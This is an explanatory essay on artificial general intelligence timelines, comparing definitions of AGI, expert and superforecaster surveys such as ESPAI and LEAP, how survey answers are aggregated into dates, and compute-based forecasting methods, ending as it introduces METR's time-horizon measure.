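# When Will Artificial General Intelligence Arrive? Forecasts, Their Track Record, and the Claim That Brain–Computer Interfaces Will Merge People with AI

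## What counts as artificial general intelligence, and who is trying to build it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Today's leading systems grew out of large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They fit neither description well, because they can write, calculate, program and discuss almost any subject but still fail at some things that most people find easy.

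Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which people in the field call timelines, range from "it is already here" to the next century. They differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use "AGI" to mean quite different things. These forecasts often come with the claim that people will keep pace with AGI by joining their minds to it through brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it.

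In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel traces the term to about 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel was never entirely happy with the term because, in his view, no real intelligence is totally general.

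In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition makes intelligence a matter of degree and sets no threshold for AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, Todd points out that an AI can improve gradually in both how many tasks it does and how well it does them, so any cut-off is arbitrary, though human level is a natural choice. That level depends on which humans are used for comparison. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Legg and others at Google DeepMind, uses skilled adults, with "competent" AGI matching their 50th percentile and "expert" AGI their 90th.

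### Six milestones, from easiest to hardest

Six milestones are common in forecasts. The order below is a judgement, because the milestones differ in kind as well as in difficulty.

The least demanding standard is Legg's "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies. Legg expected Full AGI to follow Minimal AGI by three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

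The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a term from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". The threshold is reached when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. This standard is very high but covers a single field, so a SAR might still be useless at drafting a contract. Todd thinks AI that can automate AI research could come before AI that can do most other jobs, which is why SAR is placed this early.

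OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), notes that the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Todd reads the definition strictly, as the point at which an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

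The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly collects forecasts from AI experts, from the US public and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the organisers set a test with two parts, both of which a commercially available system must pass:

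- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional (at the standard of 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same results describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the definition's 90th percentile.

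The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes tasks such as plumbing and surgery. An older definition of HLMI, from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, is much easier to meet because it only requires machines to do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Sarma and colleagues use both definitions in one report, so readers have to check which one a forecaster used when giving a date for HLMI.

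The last milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), is the same survey's term for the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. It comes last because the surveyed researchers expect it much later than HLMI, with a median forecast of 2116 for FAOL and 2047 for HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two should in principle arrive at about the same time. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap partly by the time that economic deployment takes, but the survey defines FAOL by what machines could do, whether or not any employer adopts them.

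A hypothetical system called Clerk illustrates how much the choice of definition matters. Clerk has no body and works only through a computer. In every desk job, it outperforms nine out of ten professionals on 95% of the tasks, and in AI research it outperforms the best people alive. Running it costs eight times as much as employing an equivalent person.

| Milestone | Does Clerk qualify? | Reason |
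|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Yes | It handles the cognitive tasks that most people perform. |
| SAR | Yes | An AI company would do better with Clerk alone than with its best human researchers alone. |
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on the reading | It outperforms people at desk work, but the charter has no rule on manual work, and few employers would pay eight times the wage. |
| LEAP's test | No | It is skilled enough, but the cost limit is five times human labor. |
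| HLMI | No | It cannot lay bricks, and it costs more than the workers it would replace. |
| FAOL | No | Bricklaying, nursing and cooking still need people. |

If the price of running Clerk fell by half, it would pass LEAP's test the next day without having learned anything.

Even people who share a definition of AGI can mean different things by its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used in products and workflows, and when it measurably affects the economy and society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI may not take as long. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until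 2045 could both be right.

### The dispute over whether AGI is already here

In early 2026 four professors at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal *Nature* that current large language models already are AGI. The four, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work in philosophy, data science and linguistics. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they count a system as generally intelligent if it is competent in a broad range of domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It need not be perfect, since no person is, and it need not handle every task, work the way a human mind works, or surpass people.

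They then weigh evidence in tiers, much as one would judge a stranger's intelligence. The bottom tier is adequate conversation, for which they can point to a March 2025 experiment where judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier consists of Olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem solving. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. In their view, the best models had met the lower two. They answer the objection that models invent facts by noting that people have false memories, and the objection that models have no bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence.

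Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this confuses good scores with intelligence. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measure narrow skills in isolation, and companies can train for them. Very different processes can also produce the same behavior. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds could do this even with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. The paper also describes a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

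Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for their behavior, whereas engineers know how a language model produces its output, and that mechanism is enough to explain it. This argument is hard to use as a test because engineers will know the basic operating principles of any machine they build. It is therefore unclear what evidence could satisfy Vannacci, who nonetheless allows that AGI is possible in principle. Bergen denies that the mechanism explains much: "we do not understand why we were successful."

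The technology has advanced a long way since that exchange. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents that carry out many-step jobs on their own, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or longer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the goal in unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. OpenAI also announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger, unreleased model generated the proof, and Astra formalized and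 verified it. Results on everyday computer work are lower, at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

These results weaken parts of the reply to Chen's group. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's work in mathematics as quick recombination of known techniques, applied to isolated problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but Navier–Stokes was not an obscure problem. They also called the models brittle when faced with novelty. The ARC-AGI-3 result counts against that, although the organization that runs the benchmark warns that a top score does not prove AGI. Their point about the gap between test scores and dependable work has held up better.

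The deeper disagreement is over whom to compare AI with. Chen's group compares a model with one individual human, and no individual can practice law, medicine and engineering. Most of the milestones used in forecasts compare AI with specialists in each occupation because, as Todd observes, employers don't hire people at random. A reader could accept everything Chen's group wrote in *Nature* and still think AI hasn't met LEAP's test, HLMI or FAOL. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many others, takes a third approach, scoring models against a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains borrowed from psychometrics. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with especially poor results on long-term memory.

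Company executives joined the dispute in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of Astra on September 3 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When pressed, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report of the briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Five days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, observed that neither executive had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Legg called such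 declarations premature.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which spreads the chances of AGI arriving over many years. People usually summarize it with the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. A forecaster with a median of 2040 is not predicting that AGI will arrive in that particular year. They think it could come much earlier or later, and they give some chance to it coming very soon.

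The single most likely year, which statisticians call the mode, often falls earlier than the median. Arrival cannot move back into the past, but it can slip by decades, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side. Suppose someone gives these chances for each year:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
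| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
| 2029 | 11% | 31% |
| 2030 | 9% | 40% |
| 2031 | 7% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |

The remaining 48% is spread thinly across later decades and the possibility that AGI never arrives. This person can truthfully call 2028 the most likely year and 2032 the median. A headline citing 2028 would make the forecast look more aggressive than it is, since the same person sees an 80% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

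Some forecasts give a probability for only one date. In early 2026, Todd put the chance that AI able to automate AI research would exist before 2029 at about 25%. That estimate is equally consistent with a median arrival date in the early 2030s or in the 2050s.

Many published medians are also conditional, which is easy to miss. In the spring of 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel first had its members estimate the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. Supposing that this happens, the experts then gave a 25% chance of it by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To recover the plain forecast, multiply by the 80%:

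- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

So a median of 2050 here corresponds to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that year is around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines group medians as though one person had given them all, but a gap of about seven years matters when comparing this panel with forecasters who leave out the condition.

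### Who has made AGI a goal

OpenAI has made the most explicit commitment to building AGI. In its 2018 charter, the company states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that it will try to build AGI itself. The charter sets no target year and describes the timeline as uncertain. OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

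The company has since put less weight on the term. AGI once had contractual consequences under its agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said at the Astra briefing that it no longer does. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April focus less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power. OpenAI still has the same goal, which it repeats in *Built for broad benefit*.

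Google DeepMind employs Legg as its Chief AGI Scientist. In September 2026, Legg, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). That definition is close to Legg's "full" AGI and much harder to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter. They conceded that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expected those gaps to close soon. The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view.

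In the second half of 2026, Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expected AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). By AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Most working physicists would fail that test, so predicting that AI will pass it by a given date is a stronger claim than predicting Minimal AGI by then.

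Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". Under Anthropic's safety policy, the ability of AI to do AI research on its own is a threshold for stronger safeguards. This threshold is closer to SAR than to the broad definitions of AGI. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow, but not pause, its releases of new frontier models, and Legg described the idea as "worth considering".

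Government planning is less tied to the term AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the three pillars of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, and none of these is a target date for AGI.

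## When do AI researchers expect it?

The heads of AI companies have a financial stake in AGI, so it helps to compare their predicted dates with those of a wider group. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016, with almost identical questions each time.

Most respondents get the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and the others get the one about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Both ask what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these results:

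| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, from two conferences | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738, from two conferences | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778, from six venues | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in about fourteen months. During those months, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of AI. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

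AI researchers' timelines shortened in the 2023 survey because researchers had changed their minds, not because AI Impacts invited people from four more venues. More than half of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from the earlier rounds, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less, which is harder to explain. Both rounds included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and fine-tuning a language model. Expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. Such small changes give no obvious reason to expect the automation of everything thirteen years sooner. ChatGPT may have changed how researchers felt about AI in general more than their views of particular tasks. Over a longer period, the narrower forecasts mostly moved later. By 2022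 and 2023, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey.

A separate team, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed a similar population in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at ICML or NeurIPS. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, a response rate of about 20%. The date respondents forecast did not differ significantly from the 2016 result, which is consistent with a date that hardly moved until 2022. Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, a first for a survey of this kind. The 2019 respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, the reverse of what ESPAI found a few years later.

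The most recent ESPAI round took place in 2024. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and summed up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even this round is old for this field, since respondents answered about two years before GPT-6 Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof.

### How thousands of answers become one year

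The year 2047 is the output of a calculation, and the choices made in that calculation matter. It has three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them name the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The analysts fit a curve to each person's three points. They use a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and gives a smooth line rising from 0% towards 100%.
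3. For every year, they take the average of all the individual probabilities. The headline date is the year in which this averaged curve crosses 50%.

This date can be a long way from the average of the respondents' own medians. Suppose that only two people answer, in 2026. Ana gives a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Ben gives 10% by 2050, 50% by 2100 and 90% by 2200. Their curves might look like this:

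| Year | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2040 | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 2045 | 95% | 7% | 51% |
| 2050 | 98% | 10% | 54% |
| 2100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average of Ana's median (2030) and Ben's (2100) is 2065. But the average of their probability curves reaches 50% in about 2044, because by then Ana is nearly certain and Ben's probability is a few percent.

Now suppose Ben becomes much more skeptical about the long run, keeping his early probabilities but moving his 50% year to 2300 and his 90% year to 2500. The average of the two medians rises to 2165, but the averaged curve still crosses 50% in about 2044. Ben's revision affects the averaged curve only at higher probabilities. The curve can't reach 80%, for example, until Ben's own probability reaches 60%, which now happens some time after 2300.

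The same thing happens in the real data. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 answers and found that the averaged curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843. Most respondents don't expect it to take that long, but a minority give full automation a low chance even several centuries from now, which lowers the average.

Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a few people entered enormous numbers and no answer can be low enough to offset them. Among respondents who gave the number of years until FAOL was 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

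Adamczewski also objects to the fitted curves. A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so the method sometimes distorts a person's answers. One respondent put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But the combined result barely changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that match every answer exactly.

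Two of his other choices had a much larger effect. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, and for each year he took the median probability instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. So 2047, 2073 and 2116 can all be calculated correctly from the same survey. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is a better way to combine these forecasts than the mean.

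He is much more confident that summaries should show how far the researchers disagree, which a single year can't do. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### How the wording changes the date

Asking about occupations instead of tasks has the largest effect in ESPAI. The two milestones should in principle arrive at about the same time, but the date for automating all occupations (FAOL) was later than the date for all tasks (HLMI) by 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the groups should not differ much in their beliefs about AI.

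The raw answers also differ widely between HLMI and FAOL, so the calculation did not create the gap. Among people who gave a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. The first is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who worry about a war or an economic collapse might therefore give later dates for FAOL, but they would have to be very worried for this to explain the drop from 30% to 2%.

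The other difference is what people are asked beforehand. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last to go and estimate a date for that too, so they reach the main question with a very hard case in mind. People asked only about "every task" may picture typical tasks and forget the hard ones. This seems the more likely explanation, though AI Impacts would have to vary the order of the questions to test it.

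It would also suggest that the HLMI date is too early, because the definition includes the awkward tasks. Alternatively, the concrete examples may mislead people, who struggle to imagine a machine surgeon because they picture today's hospitals and robots.

AI Impacts also uses a less direct method, which might help to choose between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. It asks researchers how far their own area has moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extends that rate into the future. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is only limited support for the HLMI date, because each projection covers one area of AI, whereas neither milestone can be reached until the slowest area gets there. The method also assumes a constant rate of progress, so its dates will be too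 late if progress is speeding up.

Another framing effect appears within the HLMI question. Respondents who were asked for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance by a given year reached 50% after 34 years. The two versions should give the same result, because both sets of answers are points on the same curve. This gap appears in every ESPAI round that Grace and colleagues compare. Combining the two groups produces a date between theirs.

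Framing affects comparisons between survey rounds less than it affects the dates themselves. AI Impacts keeps the wording the same, so any bias from the wording should be similar each time. Even the slower group's 34 years in the 2023 survey was shorter than the combined 37 years in the 2022 survey. It is therefore reasonable to trust that researchers' forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but to put much less trust in 2047 as a date.

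Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and note that the respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. Some of the forecasts support their caution. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but AI has since proved results far beyond that standard. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI, so no one can tell which experts are well calibrated on it.

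### What the forecasting panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead asks the same experts new questions roughly once a month. Most of the questions concern nearer-term events, so the forecasts can be checked against what happens. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and people from industry.

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Their median year was 2050 assuming it arrives by then, and around 2057 without that assumption. The panel's superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median was 2047 assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

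LEAP's date is slightly later than ESPAI's, which is surprising because its target is easier and its panel had more recent evidence. LEAP's test covers only non-physical work, whereas HLMI also requires machines that can do physical jobs such as fixing a boiler. The panel answered two and a half years later than the 2023 researchers, after a great deal of progress. The broader mix of experts may explain part of the difference, and so may the way the institute combines their answers.

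The resolution rule probably contributes too. Because there is no accepted test for AGI, the institute counts it as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it has.

The rule gives the question a definite answer and avoids the need to test an AI in every office job. But forecasters then have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Suppose a system first meets LEAP's two criteria in 2038, but the panelists argue for four years about whether it outperforms the best tenth of lawyers. A forecaster who foresaw all this would have to answer 2042. The dispute over whether current models already count as AGI suggests that such a delay is realistic. The panel could also decide too early, after an impressive product launch. And anyone forecasting a date in the 2060s has to guess what the panel will think after most of its current members have retired.

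A similar rule caused the institute a more serious problem in its first wave, in the summer of 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute then announced this figure as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and finish years of research in days or weeks.

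That November, a critic pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panelist might think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. She might expect 90% of the panel to choose that description if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%, but the most likely share is 10%. She could reasonably predict either share, even though she puts the chance of rapid progress at 30%.

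The institute corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A writer known as titotal, who apparently helped prompt the correction, also published a full account of the error.

The critic also objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, the slowest that panelists could choose, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some modern homes. One of the report's authors replied that this scenario was also meant to cover every slower future, since panelists only had to pick the best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. That is a fair defense of the wording, but including so much progress in the slowest option could still push people towards faster forecasts.

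The AGI question from 2026 avoids the confusion over vote shares by asking for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, that a majority of the panel will agree. It still measures beliefs about the panel's future opinion, so its dates are not directly comparable with those from surveys that ask only about the technology.

LEAP can follow individuals over time, which ESPAI mostly can't. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

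The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts, across all its questions, to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if we knew which expert to trust, that expert's forecast would still be uncertain.

LEAP's AGI dates are only seven months old, but some forecasters have changed their minds considerably since then. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a narrower milestone than AGI. Its most bullish member had previously given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Because of the narrower milestone and because they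 have long been among the more aggressive forecasters, their update doesn't show what LEAP's experts would say today, but it does make the spring survey a poor guide to opinion in December.

### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

Critics of ESPAI often point to its low response rate. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and about 15% took part. If those who answered were unusually excited or worried about advanced AI, the forecast dates could be badly skewed.

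AI Impacts tried to prevent this. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50 each. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few people quit because the questions annoyed them. A comparable survey of AI researchers by another team had a response rate of only 4%.

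AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited, so this could not shift the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They tend to expect HLMI sooner than others, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

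Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. This eases concerns about bias but raises doubts about how much expertise respondents had on this question.

The group that a survey sets out to reach matters far more than who replies. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of extreme risks, asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers made public. They answered only about two months before LEAP's panelists did:

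| Respondents | Date | What must exist | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI that could fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that most panelists agree outperforms top professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
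| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Half of the attendees chose a year between 2031 and 2036. The latest answer was 2045, which is still earlier than the median forecast from LEAP's experts.

The definitions can't account for much of this gap. The summit's definition is easier to meet in that AI could still be unable to do almost a tenth of jobs, but it includes a lot of manual work, which LEAP's excludes. Several summit attendees said that physical jobs made their forecasts later, in one case by one to three years. LEAP's resolution rule presumably makes its dates somewhat later too, but hardly by seventeen years.

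The more important difference is how people come to attend. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to build a career around its dangers, and even less chance of becoming a leader in the field. The attendees also tend to know each other and read the same arguments, so their 59 answers provide less evidence than 59 independent answers would. The organizers warned that the group was self-selected, although they were discussing its estimates of risk, not of when AGI will arrive.

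Earlier surveys show a milder version of the same effect. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013, using their easier definition of HLMI. The median answer was 2040 among people from AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited authors in AI. People who choose to attend an AGI conference presumably think AGI is a practical prospect.

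*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

None of this shows that the people with early dates are wrong. Anthropic's staff see the technology up close, and the summit's attendees have spent far more time on the question than a typical ESPAI respondent. The process that selects people who believe in early AGI also selects people who know a lot about it, and a survey can't separate the two effects. The best available check is how accurate each group's shorter-term forecasts have been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated progress.

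## How are arrival dates calculated from trends in AI progress?

Forecasters can calculate an arrival date for AGI by choosing something measurable, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can do, deciding what level AGI would require, and extending the recent trend until it reaches that level. The present level and the recent rate of growth are fairly easy to measure, but the required level is mostly a matter of judgement and causes much of the disagreement between forecasts.

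### Estimating the computation a brain needs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shared a long draft report on the arrival of "transformative AI". The term means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so it describes an effect on society, whereas most definitions of AGI describe an ability. Cotra's method became known as biological anchors because its starting figures come from biology. It has four steps:

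1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra started from about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations per second.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine to do comparable work.
3. Project the year in which somebody could afford that much, given cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms and bigger budgets.
4. Repeat this for several answers to step 2, then combine the results, giving more weight to the more plausible answers.

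Step 2 is by far the hardest. Cotra's lowest anchor is the computation one person's brain performs while they grow up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), this comes to 10²⁴ operations. The highest anchor, about 10⁴¹ operations, covers all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size if it learned about as efficiently as existing networks do.

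The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, but the method can produce a usable range of dates because affordable computation grows exponentially. Suppose the largest training run anyone can pay for today is 10²⁶ operations. Chip prices halve every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the computation required over the same period, and budgets double every five years. Together these add up to one doubling per year (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2). If transformative AI needs 10³⁰ operations, it is 13 doublings away, or about 13 years. If it needs a thousand times as much, it is about 23 years away, only ten years later.

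Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because progress had been surprisingly fast and partly because AI that automated research might transform the world before it could do everything else people do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected that evolution, brains and computers use computation in such different ways that we can learn little about one from the others. This objection is strong against the lowest and highest anchors but weaker against the middle ones, which rely on how real neural networks learn. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, but warn that the influential models built on these trends lack independent validation.

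### Timing tasks with people

Biological anchors don't measure what AI systems can already do. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has developed a more direct measure of progress, the time horizon. This is the length of tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

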